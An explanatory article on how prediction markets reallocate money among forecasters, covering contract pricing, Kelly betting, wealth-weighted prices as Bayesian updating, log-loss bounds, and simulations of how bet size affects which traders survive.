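# How money sorts forecasters in prediction markets: losses, exit and growing stakes

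## How a prediction market scores forecasters in money

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims on uncertain events, such as an election result or a central bank's next decision. The current price of a claim serves as a forecast because it moves as people bet on their differing opinions. Traders tend to make money when they forecast better than the price and lose it when they forecast worse. Supporters of these markets often conclude that, over many bets, losses should push out poor forecasters and leave good ones with more to bet, so that the price mostly reflects the opinions of people who have been right before. Whether that happens, and how fast, depends first on what a trade rewards.

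Research on the subject draws heavily on four markets. The University of Iowa has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988, mainly on elections, with a $500 limit on each trader's position. PredictIt opened in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington, dealt mostly in American politics, and for years limited each trader to $850 on a contract. Kalshi, an American exchange, opened in 2021 under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket, which started in 2020, takes payment in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar and records trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can follow the gains and losses of individual accounts.

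### Contracts, prices and the two sides of a trade

The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, call this a winner-takes-all contract, as opposed to one whose payout rises with some number. The first Iowa market used the second kind, which paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a candidate won. Contracts pay at resolution, when the exchange or a judge it has appointed declares the outcome.

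Contracts are created in pairs. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Robin Hanson, 1990), an early proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, illustrates this with a bet on Monday's weather. A bank sells anyone a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it stays dry. The bank takes no risk because exactly one coupon will pay. The buyer can keep the coupon for the outcome they expect and sell the other. Likewise, a pair of $1 contracts pays $1 in total, so if "yes" costs $0.60, "no" costs about $0.40. At resolution, one side gains what the other loses, and traders pay any fee the exchange charges.

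Each trade has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts a posted offer. Suppose the best posted offers are to buy "yes" at $0.58 and to sell it at $0.60. A taker who wants "yes" immediately pays $0.60, and would get back only $0.58 by selling it a second later. This two-cent gap, called the spread, is a cost to impatient traders and a possible source of income for patient ones, so traders may be able to profit from something other than forecasting.

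People read the price as the market's probability for the event, so $0.60 means 60%. In doing so, they assume that traders care only about their average gain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that price and probability can differ when the event changes how much people need money. Someone who fears losing their job in a recession might pay $0.25 for a contract on a recession they think only 20% likely, because the dollar would arrive when they most needed it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think the assumption is reasonable for most prediction markets, where the sums at risk are typically small.

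### What one trade pays

Take a trader who buys one "yes" contract at $0.60. If the event happens, the contract pays $1 and the trader gains $0.40. If it does not, the trader loses the $0.60. Suppose the true probability is 0.70. Then the average result is

0.70 × $0.40 − 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.28 − $0.18 = $0.10.

If *q* is the true probability and *p* is the price, the same sum is *q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *q* − *p*. This difference is the buyer's edge, or expected profit per contract. The trader who sold the contract has an edge of minus ten cents.

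The trader's own forecast does not appear in the formula. It only determines which side they take, and their edge then depends on the true probability and the price. A trader has a positive edge only when the price is wrong and they take the right side, so a forecaster who agrees with the price has nothing to gain from trading, however good the forecast. For example, someone who correctly gives a 95% chance to an event priced at $0.95 has an edge of zero.

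The same skill therefore earns less as prices improve. Hanson writes that Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, bet against the bookmaker William Hill at odds taken from the official British weather service. According to Hanson, Corbyn made about 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them. William Hill then adjusted the odds, after which Corbyn's profits could have shrunk even if his forecasts were as good as before.

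Traders can also sell before resolution, in which case their profit or loss depends on the sale price instead of the event. In the summer of 2003 an offshore exchange listed a contract that paid $1 if John Poindexter, whom Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe as the head of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, was out of the job by the end of August. The contract traded at $0.40 early on. It jumped to about $0.80 on July 31, when reports cited insiders who knew of a coming resignation, then slid back toward $0.50 during August. On August 12 Poindexter issued a letter of resignation and the price closed at $0.96. A trader who bought at $0.80 because of the reports and sold at $0.50 lost $0.30 per contract, despite being right that Poindexter would resign.

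### Money compared with points

Forecasting tournaments usually keep score in points. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The two systems can rank the same people quite differently. The four forecasters below trade the contract from the last example, which has a price of $0.60 and a true probability of 0.70. Each buys one contract on whichever side they think is underpriced.

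| Forecast | Trade | Average profit | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | buys "yes" at $0.60 | +$0.10 | 0.273 |
| 0.70 | buys "yes" at $0.60 | +$0.10 | 0.210 |
| 0.60 | none | $0 | 0.220 |
| 0.50 | buys "no" at $0.40 | −$0.10 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who said 0.95 has the worst Brier score of the four but earns as much per contract as the one who knew the exact probability, because profit on a single contract depends only on being on the right side of the price. The overconfident forecaster is penalized through the size of their stake, since they will probably want to buy far too many contracts. The forecaster who said 0.60 is the second most accurate and makes nothing. Profit is therefore an incomplete measure of accuracy, and knowing a forecaster's accuracy is not enough to predict what they would earn.

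Unlike points alone, money changes how much influence a forecaster has next time. Suppose a researcher averages ten people's forecasts of an event. Nine say 0.70 and one says 0.10, so the average is 0.64. If the tenth person has been wildly wrong for a year, their Brier score will be poor, but the average will still be 0.64. Their forecast counts as much as the others until the researcher decides to weight the answers by past record. In a market, losing money reduces a bad forecaster's influence without anyone having to make that decision.

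Traders with more money can move the price further because they can buy more of the posted offers. Suppose makers are offering 200 "yes" contracts at $0.60, another 300 at $0.62 and 500 at $0.65. A trader with $120 can buy only the first batch. A trader with $631 can buy all thousand, which leaves the cheapest remaining offer somewhere above $0.65. If both believe, correctly, that the probability is 0.70, the richer one moves the price closer to the truth, but the expected profit per contract falls from $0.10 on the first batch to $0.08 on the second and $0.05 on the third. Hanson relies on the same fact to answer the worry that rich people would have too much say, since people can use their influence in a market only by risking the loss of it.

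### What it means to drive a forecaster out

Writers say that markets "drive out" bad forecasters, but the phrase covers very different outcomes. Two more terms help distinguish them. A trader's bankroll is the money they have set aside for betting, and their stake is the part of it they risk on one bet.

The worst outcome for a trader is ruin, the loss of their whole bankroll. A trader who spends it all on one event's contracts at $0.60 each is ruined if the event doesn't happen, however large their edge was, so even good forecasters can be ruined if they bet recklessly. Ruin need not be permanent, since a trader with a salary can deposit more.

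A trader can choose to leave the market before going broke. Someone who starts with $1,000, loses $200 over a few months and concludes that they have no talent for forecasting can withdraw the remaining $800. The price then no longer reflects their opinion, just as if they had gone broke, but they have lost much less. Unlike ruin, this kind of exit depends on traders reading their results correctly. Some bad forecasters will blame bad luck and stay, and some good ones will leave after a poor start.

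A trader can also stay in the market but lose influence over the price. Wealth share is one trader's money as a fraction of all the money that traders hold in the market. Someone with $1,000 in a market that holds $10,000 has a share of 10%. If they lose half of it to the other traders, their share falls to 5%, and if new traders then deposit another $10,000, it falls to 2.5% even though they have lost no more money. A trader who always stakes a small fraction of their remaining money may never run out, but their share can shrink until their bets barely affect the price. Most of the formal theory concerns this gradual loss of share.

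Successful traders' stakes can grow for two reasons. The first is that their bankrolls grow. A trader who always stakes 5% of the bankroll bets $50 out of $1,000 and $75 out of $1,500. The second is that a run of wins can make traders more confident, so they stake a larger share. If the same trader starts staking 10%, the bet rises to $150 instead of $75. This confidence speeds up the sorting if the wins came from skill, but if they came from luck, a poor forecaster gains undeserved influence and stands to lose it faster. Lucky wins also increase a poor forecaster's influence when the percentage staked stays fixed, though by less, because the winnings still buy more contracts.

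### Where the idea comes from

The argument is older than modern prediction markets and was first made about firms. Economists commonly assume that firms maximise profit, though real managers do not solve the equations. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that they do not need to, because "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes this passage at the start of its survey. A firm's survival depends on the profit it actually made, whatever reasoning, if any, led to it.

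Alchian added the qualification that firms survive by doing better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone in it is loafing. Likewise, a mediocre forecaster can make money for years in a prediction market full of worse ones, but would lose money in a market of better forecasters.

In the literature on firms, Blume and Easley find two ways that losses force a firm out of the market. A loss-making firm that pays for its operations out of past earnings eventually uses them up. If it depends on outside money instead, investors will not supply more and may withdraw what they have already put in. Similarly, a private trader with a fixed bankroll who keeps losing eventually runs out of money. A professional who bets with other people's money can also lose investors' backing, and may have to stop well before the money runs out.

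In 1953 Milton Friedman made two similar arguments, one about firms, like Alchian's, and one about currency speculators, as part of his case for floating exchange rates. The blog The Market Monetarist summarises the second in *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3*. Speculators who buy a currency when it is overvalued and sell when it is undervalued make no money in the long run and soon have to find other work, so those who remain are mostly people whose trades push the rate toward its proper value. Lars Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* gives a counterexample. In its model, when shocks to money supply growth persist, speculators make the exchange rate more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. When the shocks are temporary, Friedman's claim holds. A prediction market has an advantage here over a currency market because its contracts resolve.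 A trader who holds a contract to the end is paid according to the event, not the next buyer's opinion.

By 1964 Paul Cootner had stated the claim about investors in nearly its present form. If a group consistently forecast stock prices better than average, he argued, it would accumulate wealth, its forecasts would carry more and more weight, and prices would move closer to true values. Economists now call this the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley conclude that later theory supports it only in some kinds of economy.

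Hanson applied the argument to betting on questions of fact. The 1990 paper proposed "idea futures", in which scientists and anyone else could bet on disputed claims, and those who bet wisely would gain capital and with it more influence over the consensus. Hanson answered the objection that fools would dominate such a market by arguing that most people who play commodity markets "lose their stake and quit within a year", which leaves those markets to the minority who have played and not gone broke. *Could gambling save science* (Hanson 1995), the version in the journal *Social Epistemology*, repeats this claim. The 1990 paper advised readers who think they know of a market with obviously wrong prices to put their money where their mouth is, and the 1995 version challenges them to do so.

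Hanson's 1990 paper cites no source for its remark that most commodity traders go broke and are gone within a year, although it does cite one for its figure on compulsive gambling. Studies of futures accounts going back to the 1940s have found that speculators as a group lose money after commissions and that many accounts trade only once or nearly so. These findings are consistent with Hanson's remark, but they don't confirm that most traders are gone within a year. They also don't show that the traders who stay are good forecasters, since a trader can avoid going broke by betting small or by being lucky.

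## How settled bets move money from worse forecasters to better ones

Each time an event resolves, money passes from one side of the market to the other. The amount depends on what the traders staked, so a theory of how money sorts forecasters needs a rule for the size of bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assumed that every trader uses the Kelly rule, a bet-sizing formula also used in blackjack and stock-market investing. From this, they derived the market price, each trader's wealth after a bet, and a limit on how much worse the price can be as a forecast than the best trader's predictions.

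### How much a Kelly bettor stakes

A trader who thinks a contract is underpriced would maximise their average profit by spending their whole bankroll on it, but ruin becomes almost certain over many such bets. Staking the same few dollars every time avoids ruin but leaves most of the winnings idle. Kelly betting is a compromise in which the trader stakes the fraction of their bankroll that, given their beliefs, maximises its long-run growth rate. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced the idea with a gambler who receives advance information about the outcomes of bets at fair odds. The gambler's money can grow exponentially, at a maximum rate equal to the rate at which the information arrives.

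Because each bet multiplies the bankroll by some factor, the way to maximise long-run growth is to maximise the average logarithm of the bankroll after the bet. Let *p* be the price, as before, and let *b* be the trader's belief, meaning the probability they give to the event. If they spend a fraction *f* of the bankroll on "yes" contracts, each dollar of the bankroll turns into 1 − *f* + *f*/*p* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *f* dollars if it does not. The trader therefore chooses *f* to maximise

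*b* ln(1 − *f* + *f*/*p*) + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*f* = (*b* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

The top of this fraction is the edge the trader thinks they have, and the bottom is the profit on a winning contract. By the same rule, a trader who thinks the event is overpriced buys "no" contracts at 1 − *p* and spends (*p* − *b*)/*p* of their bankroll.

The four forecasters from the earlier example faced a price of $0.60 and a true probability of 0.70. If each has $1,000 and follows the Kelly rule, their results are as follows.

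| Belief | Stake | Bankroll if the event happens | Bankroll if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $875 on "yes" | $1,583 | $125 |
| 0.70 | $250 on "yes" | $1,167 | $750 |
| 0.60 | none | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.50 | $167 on "no" | $833 | $1,250 |

When each trader bought a single contract, the overconfident forecaster earned as much as the one who knew the true probability. With stakes set by the formula, the overconfident forecaster risks seven-eighths of their money on an event that has a 30% chance of not happening. For a trader who is completely certain, the formula gives a fraction of 1 at any price, so they stake everything and lose it all the first time they are wrong.

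### Why the price is an average weighted by wealth

Each "yes" contract is paired with a "no" contract, so the price must settle where optimists want as many "yes" contracts as pessimists want "no" contracts. Beygelzimer and colleagues imagine an auctioneer who finds this price and takes no cut.

Let *w* be a trader's wealth share. An optimist spends *w*(*b* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) on contracts that cost *p* each, so they want

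*w*(*b* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

of them. A pessimist spends *w*(*p* − *b*)/*p* on contracts that cost 1 − *p* each, so they want

*w*(*p* − *b*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

Both expressions have the same denominator, which cancels when the two sides are equal. What remains is the condition that *w*(*b* − *p*), added up over all traders, comes to zero. Since the wealth shares add up to 1, this means that

*p* = the sum of *w* × *b* over all traders.

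The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If someone who holds 10% of the money raises their belief by 0.20, the price goes up by 0.02.

Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their derivation as a simpler version of one the economist Mark Rubinstein published in the 1970s. *Machine Learning Markets* (2011) derives the same formula for a market of computer programs that classify data. It adds that if the programs earned their wealth through past performance, the price in effect weights them by that performance.

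Suppose three traders have $100 each. Ana thinks an event has a probability of 0.3, Ben thinks 0.5 and Cleo thinks 0.8. Their money is equal, so the price is the average of their beliefs, $0.533. Cleo stakes $57.14 on "yes" and gets about 107 contracts. Ana stakes $43.75 on "no". Ben's estimate is close to the price, so he stakes only $6.25, also on "no". Together, Ana and Ben also get about 107 contracts, so the two sides match.

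### What each trader has after resolution

Putting the Kelly stake back into the expressions for the bankroll gives a simple result. If the event happens, the trader's wealth changes by a factor of

*b*/*p*,

and if it does not, by a factor of

(1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*).

The same two factors apply to optimists and pessimists. Traders gain when they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market price implied, and lose when they gave it a lower one.

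If the event happens, Ana's $100 becomes $100 × 0.3/0.533 = $56.25. Ben has $93.75 and Cleo has $150. The total is still $300, but Cleo now holds half of it instead of a third.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose an observer who never trades starts with three equally likely hypotheses, that events of this kind happen 30%, 50% or 80% of the time. When an event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the event under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall chance of the event, which is 0.533. The hypotheses end up with probabilities of 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5, which are exactly the shares of the $300 that Ana, Ben and Cleo hold.

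The match is exact for any number of traders because the price and the observer's overall probability are both the sum of *w* × *b*. Wealth before the bet corresponds to the prior, the observer's opinion before the evidence, and wealth after the bet corresponds to the revised opinion. The traders don't need to know Bayes' rule or change their minds.

The process can start badly because a market's starting shares depend on how much money each trader brought, whereas an observer can choose a prior by judging which hypotheses are plausible. A rich newcomer therefore has a large share before making any forecasts.

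### A second bet

Suppose a similar event comes up and nobody has changed their mind. Cleo now has more money, so the price rises to $0.6125. The table shows how all three traders fare when the first event happens and the second does not.

| Trader | Belief | First stake | After the first event happens | Second stake | After the second event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | $43.75 on "no" | $56.25 | $28.70 on "no" | $101.61 |
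| Ben | 0.5 | $6.25 on "no" | $93.75 | $17.22 on "no" | $120.97 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | $57.14 on "yes" | $150.00 | $72.58 on "yes" | $77.42 |

The price has moved toward Cleo's belief, so the edge she thinks she has shrinks from $0.27 to $0.19 per contract, and she stakes 48% of her bankroll instead of 57%. But her bankroll has grown by half, so her stake still rises from about $57 to about $73. She is no more confident than before, and the increase comes entirely from her winnings.

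When the second event fails, Cleo drops to $77, well below the $100 she started with. This could easily happen even if she were the best forecaster possible. If the true probability of each event were 0.8, as she believes, at least one of the two would fail 36% of the time, and she would then finish with less than $100. Two bets are far too few to show which of these three traders forecasts best.

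The order of the results doesn't affect the final amounts. If the second event had happened instead of the first, the second price and the stakes would have been different, but all three would still have finished with the same money. Bayes' rule likewise gives the same answer whichever order the evidence arrives in.

### Money that moves before resolution

In this model each bet resolves before the next begins, but real traders often hold a contract for months while news comes in and opinions change. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the price formula to Kelly bettors who already hold positions. The price is still a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, but each trader's wealth now includes their contracts, valued at the current price.

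In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice bet $50 each on a basketball game, placing bets at the start of each quarter. Bob's probabilities that the home team will win are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%. Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average Brier scores are equal because they gave the same four probabilities in a different order, but Alice wins $9.45 from Bob.

Bob first buys "yes" at $0.65. He then comes to agree with Alice that the game is even, which leaves his portfolio worth about $45. Next, Alice raises her estimate to 80% and buys from Bob at about $0.66, and a quarter later he agrees with her again. Once they agree, neither has reason to hold a position against the other, so their bets cancel out and the result of the game no longer matters to them.

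Bob lost money because he reached each view later than Alice did. His losses are evidence of her skill if each new view was better informed than the one before it. But Alice would also have made money if they had both become overly enthusiastic by mistake and she had done so first.

Beuoy also simulated a game like volleyball, in which two forecasting models bet against each other after every point. The correct model gave each team a 50% chance of winning any point, and its rival gave one team 53%. Over 10,000 simulated games, the correct model finished with more money only 55.1% of the time. Against a rival that overreacted to the last ten points, it finished ahead 96.0% of the time. Forecasters who keep changing their minds for no good reason lose money quickly in this kind of market because they buy high and sell low, while those with a steady, slightly wrong opinion lose much less in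 a single game.

### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it does not. A lower loss is better, and a forecaster's total loss is the sum of their losses over all events. The price is also a forecast, so it has a log loss too.

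Log loss is the natural measure here because Kelly bettors gain and lose money according to it. When an event happens, a trader's wealth changes by a factor of *b*/*p*. The logarithm of that factor is ln *b* − ln *p*, which is the price's log loss minus the trader's. The same is true when the event fails. Over a series of bets the differences add up, so

final wealth share = starting wealth share × *e*^(*L* − *L*ᵢ),

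where *L* is the total log loss of the price and *L*ᵢ is that of trader *i*. Ben's results confirm this. Over the two events his total loss was 1.386 and the price's was 1.577. The difference is 0.190, and $100 × *e*^0.190 is $120.97.

The limit on the price's log loss now takes one more step. Nobody can hold more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1:

*w*ᵢ × *e*^(*L* − *L*ᵢ) ≤ 1,

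where *w*ᵢ is the trader's starting share. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ).

This holds for every trader, including the one who turns out to have forecast best. If 100 traders start with equal money, the price's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. That limit does not grow with the number of events, so over 1,000 events it averages less than 0.005 per event.

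The proof makes no assumption about how events come about. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes to make the market forecast badly, and it holds however traders change their beliefs between events.

However, the limit depends on how much money the best forecaster had at the start. If that trader began with one ten-thousandth of the money, the price's loss can exceed the trader's by up to 9.2, twice the limit for a trader who began with a hundredth. The comparison also covers only traders who are in the market. If all of them give a probability of 0.9 to events that happen half the time, the price will stay at $0.90 while they remain in the market, and no money will change hands.

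### Which kind of accuracy the sorting rewards

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) applies the same wealth update to events with any number of outcomes. The price cancels when one trader's wealth is divided by another's, so the ratio between two Kelly bettors' bankrolls depends only on their starting money and the difference between their total log losses. Other traders affect how much money the two have, but not which of them gains relative to the other.

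If the same kind of event keeps recurring with a fixed true probability, the average difference in log loss between traders converges, and the trader whose belief has the lowest average log loss almost surely ends up with nearly all the money. That trader's belief can still be wrong. If the true probability in the example were 0.7, Cleo's 0.8 would have a lower average log loss than Ben's 0.5 or Ana's 0.3. In the long run she would take almost all the money, and the price would approach $0.80 and stay too high. Alchian made the same point about firms, which need only do better than their actual competitors.

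Most traders learn as they go, but Easley and colleagues show that learning may not keep a trader from being driven out. One of their traders has a short list of possible probabilities that includes the true one, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Another uses a standard learning algorithm that needs no such list. The second trader steadily improves, and their average shortfall per bet shrinks toward zero. But wealth depends on the *total* shortfall, which keeps growing, so their share of wealth also shrinks to zero. If the true probability is missing from the list, the result is reversed and the second trader drives out the first.

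Log loss does not always agree with other measures of accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecast has a better average Brier score than the prices, but a Kelly bettor who trusts it loses 28% of their bankroll on average. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the Kelly rule, which treats the forecast as if it were the truth. The forecaster gave only 4% to the outcome that happens 80% of the time, while the prices gave it 10%. This mistake shows up in the average log loss, which is 2.73 for the forecast and 2.09 for the prices. By this measure the forecaster was worse than the market and should lose money. In a market of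 Kelly bettors, people therefore lose heavily when something they called nearly impossible happens, even if their forecasts are good by another standard.

### A hundred traders with fixed beliefs

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a larger market of 100 Kelly bettors. Each bettor started with the same amount of money and a random belief, between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event. The bettors bet on the same kind of event 150 times without changing their beliefs. The true probability was 0.5.

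Although every trader's beliefs stayed fixed, the price closely followed the proportion of events that had happened so far. It moved only because money passed between traders. A run of successes made the optimists richer, which raised the price, and a run of failures lowered it.

The researchers also looked at how wealth was distributed among traders after 15 events, 10 of which had happened. The richest traders put the probability near two-thirds. Wealth plotted against belief followed the Beta(11, 6) distribution almost exactly. An observer who starts with no idea of the true probability and sees 10 successes and 5 failures would reach the same distribution using Bayes' rule.

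Wealth fits the Beta(11, 6) curve because ten successes and five failures leave each trader with wealth proportional to *b*¹⁰(1 − *b*)⁵, which is the formula for that curve apart from a constant. The price drops out of the comparison because it changes everyone's wealth by the same factor. The average of the curve is 11/17, so the price after those fifteen bets would be about $0.65.

The true probability was 0.5, but after fifteen bets the most accurate traders did not have the most money. According to the curve, a trader who believed 0.5 had about 1.5 times their starting money, while one who believed two-thirds had about 3.4 times theirs. Traders with extreme beliefs had already lost almost everything. Those bets were enough to remove the influence of someone who thought the probability was 0.1, but too few to show that 0.5 was more accurate than 0.67, because the results so far fit 0.67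 better.

### Where real traders depart from the model

The results rest on several assumptions. Traders pay no fees and never deposit or withdraw money, so their wealth changes only through bets. They are all Kelly bettors and price-takers, who ignore the effect of their own trades on the price.

Wealth no longer reliably reflects past accuracy once traders can add new money. After the first event Ana has $56.25. If she then deposits $43.75, she is back to $100, and the next price is about $0.573 instead of $0.6125. The deposit restores part of the influence on the price that she lost through her mistake.

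Price-taking is plausible when thousands of people make small trades, but not when there are only three traders. Cleo buys every "yes" contract in the first bet. If she accounted for how much her demand raises the price, she would buy fewer contracts and pay less for each, and the price would be further from her belief.

The traders also learn nothing from the price. When Ana sees a price of $0.533, she might reasonably wonder what the others know and raise her estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, perfectly rational traders would defer to the price completely and so have no reason to trade. A trader who defers partly bets as if staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. The price is then still a weighted average, but the weights depend on traders' confidence as well as their wealth.

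When traders are not Kelly bettors, the price may not equal the wealth-weighted average belief. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a money-weighted average as a benchmark, but notes that it need not hold when people have different budgets or attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo cared only about their average profit, and staked all their money on any contract that looked cheap. The bets would balance at a price of $0.50. Ana and Cleo would each stake $100, and Ben would stay out because he sees no edge at that price. Either Ana or Cleo would lose everything, whichever way the event went.

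A Kelly bettor will come to dominate any other kind of trader whose log loss is equal or worse. But they may also take money from a trader who forecasts better and sizes bets badly, which may make the price less accurate. For this reason, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that prediction markets could offer Kelly betting as an explicit option. In their simulations, wealth still shifted among the Kelly bettors according to Bayes' rule, even when other traders did not use Kelly betting.

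The auctioneer is another simplification, since real traders arrive at different times. In *Interpreting prediction markets*, Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid simulated Kelly bettors who trade one at a time with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. Each trader had seen six flips of a biased coin and bet on the next one. After almost every trade, the price was some distance from the traders' average belief, because it had just moved toward the last trader's belief. The average of all prices so far was much closer to the traders' average belief. In such a market, a single price may depend more on who traded last than on who has the most money.

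*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) tested a version of the model on real people's forecasts from ProbabilitySports, an online contest in which participants gave probabilities for American football games. The contest had no betting market, so the researchers simulated one. They treated each participant as a Kelly bettor who bets as if the true probability were halfway between their own forecast and the market price, and they carried gains and losses over from game to game.

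On the contest's score, a rescaled Brier score in which higher is better, the simulated market's prices beat a plain average of everyone's forecasts in two of five seasons. The market won clearly in 2000, by 3,090 to 2,561, and narrowly in 2003. The plain average won the other three seasons, including 2004, by 3,371 to 3,203. The best individual participant beat both every year.

This doesn't contradict the limit on log loss, since the contest used a different score and the simulated traders adjusted their forecasts toward the price. But it suggests the limit may be weak over a single season. There were about 250 games a year, and 2,231 participants in 2004. For that many Kelly bettors with equal starting money, the price's total log loss could exceed the best trader's by up to ln 2,231, or 7.7, which is about 0.03 per game. By comparison, always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per game.

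Early results can be misleading, as Dani and colleagues found when they tested a related method that also gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The method gave a lot of weight to some participants whose aggressive forecasts happened to be right in the first few games. In later games, following them often did more harm than good.

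## How bet size decides who survives

When every trader follows the Kelly rule, wealth shifts toward traders with lower log loss, and the one with the lowest average ends up with nearly all the money. Real traders often bet much more or much less than the rule prescribes. Overbetting can shrink an accurate trader's bankroll to almost nothing, while a bad forecaster who bets very little can stay in the market indefinitely.

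### Good forecasts with stakes that are too large

Suppose a trader can repeatedly buy "yes" contracts at $0.50 on events that each have a true probability of 0.60. The trader knows the probability, so they have an edge of $0.10 per contract, and their bets are too small to move the price. If they stake a fraction *f* of their bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average growth rate per bet, measured in logarithms, is

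0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The Kelly stake here is 20%. The last column of the table gives the bankroll after 100 bets for someone who starts with $1,000 and wins exactly 60 of them.

| Stake | Average profit per bet, as a share of the bankroll | Growth rate per bet | Bankroll after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | +1.5% | $4,500 |
| 20% | 4% | +2.0% | $7,490 |
| 30% | 6% | +1.5% | $4,370 |
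| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $783 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% | $33 |

Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39% of the bankroll, nearly twice the Kelly amount. At 50%, each loss halves the bankroll, and the trader needs about 1.7 wins to recover from it. They average only 1.5 wins per loss, so the bankroll shrinks over time even though each bet has a positive expected return.

The average profit rises with the stake, which makes overbetting look attractive. If many people staked half their bankroll on each bet, their average bankroll after 100 bets would be about $13.8 million. But about half of that average would come from the roughly one in 500,000 people who win at least 82 bets, while someone with ordinary luck would have $33.

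Overbetting has the same effect on a bankroll as a bad forecast. At a price of $0.50, a Kelly bettor would stake half their money only if they believed the probability was 0.75. A trader who correctly believes it is 0.60 but stakes half anyway gains and loses exactly what that bettor would. The trader's implied belief, meaning the belief that would make their stake the Kelly stake, is therefore 0.75. That forecast has a higher average log loss than the price of $0.50, so the trader loses money to the market despite knowing the true probability.

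### Bad forecasts with small stakes

Suppose another small trader in the same market believes the probability is 0.80. Their Kelly stake is 60% of their bankroll, which shrinks by 8.5% per bet. If they stake only a third of the Kelly amount, they bet 20%, the same as a Kelly bettor who knows the true probability, and their bankroll grows as fast as possible. A fractional Kelly bettor's implied belief lies between their own belief and the price, and it moves closer to the price as the fraction gets smaller. In this case it happens to be exactly 0.60.

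A small trader can rely on the price staying at $0.50, but when a few traders hold all the money, the price depends on which of them is richer. Kets, Pennock and colleagues studied this case in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014). In their main example, two traders bet against each other repeatedly on events with a true probability of 0.6. The pessimist always believes the probability is 0.3, and the optimist always believes it is 0.8. Both stake the same fraction of the Kelly amount. The price is still the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

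Kets and colleagues proved that when both traders bet full Kelly, the optimist takes nearly all the money. The optimist's average log loss is 0.78, against the pessimist's 0.87. The price goes to $0.80, which is wrong by 0.20.

When the traders bet one hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive. On average, the pessimist holds about 40% of the money and the optimist about 60%, which puts the average price at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60, the true probability. To get these results, the researchers simulated the market 1,000 times for 100,000 bets each and averaged the last 10,000 bets of each run. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the average price approaches the true probability as the stakes shrink toward zero.

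They also added a third trader who believes the probability is 0.5. When the traders bet one hundredth of the Kelly stake, all three survive and the average price is again $0.60. As the stakes grow, the pessimist drops out first. Near the full Kelly stake, only the third trader survives, and the price is close to $0.50.

Small stakes protect the pessimist. Suppose the optimist already has nearly all the money, so the price is close to $0.80. "No" contracts then cost about $0.20 and pay out 40% of the time, so the pessimist has a large edge when buying them, even though the pessimist's estimate of 0.3 is further from the truth than the price is. The table shows how the pessimist's bankroll changes at that price.

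| Fraction of Kelly | Stake on "no" | Bankroll multiplied by, if the event fails | Bankroll multiplied by, if it happens | Growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 3.50 | 0.38 | −8.7% |
| 1/2 | 31.3% | 2.25 | 0.69 | +10.0% |
| 1/4 | 15.6% | 1.63 | 0.84 | +9.2% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 1.03 | 0.99 | +0.6% |

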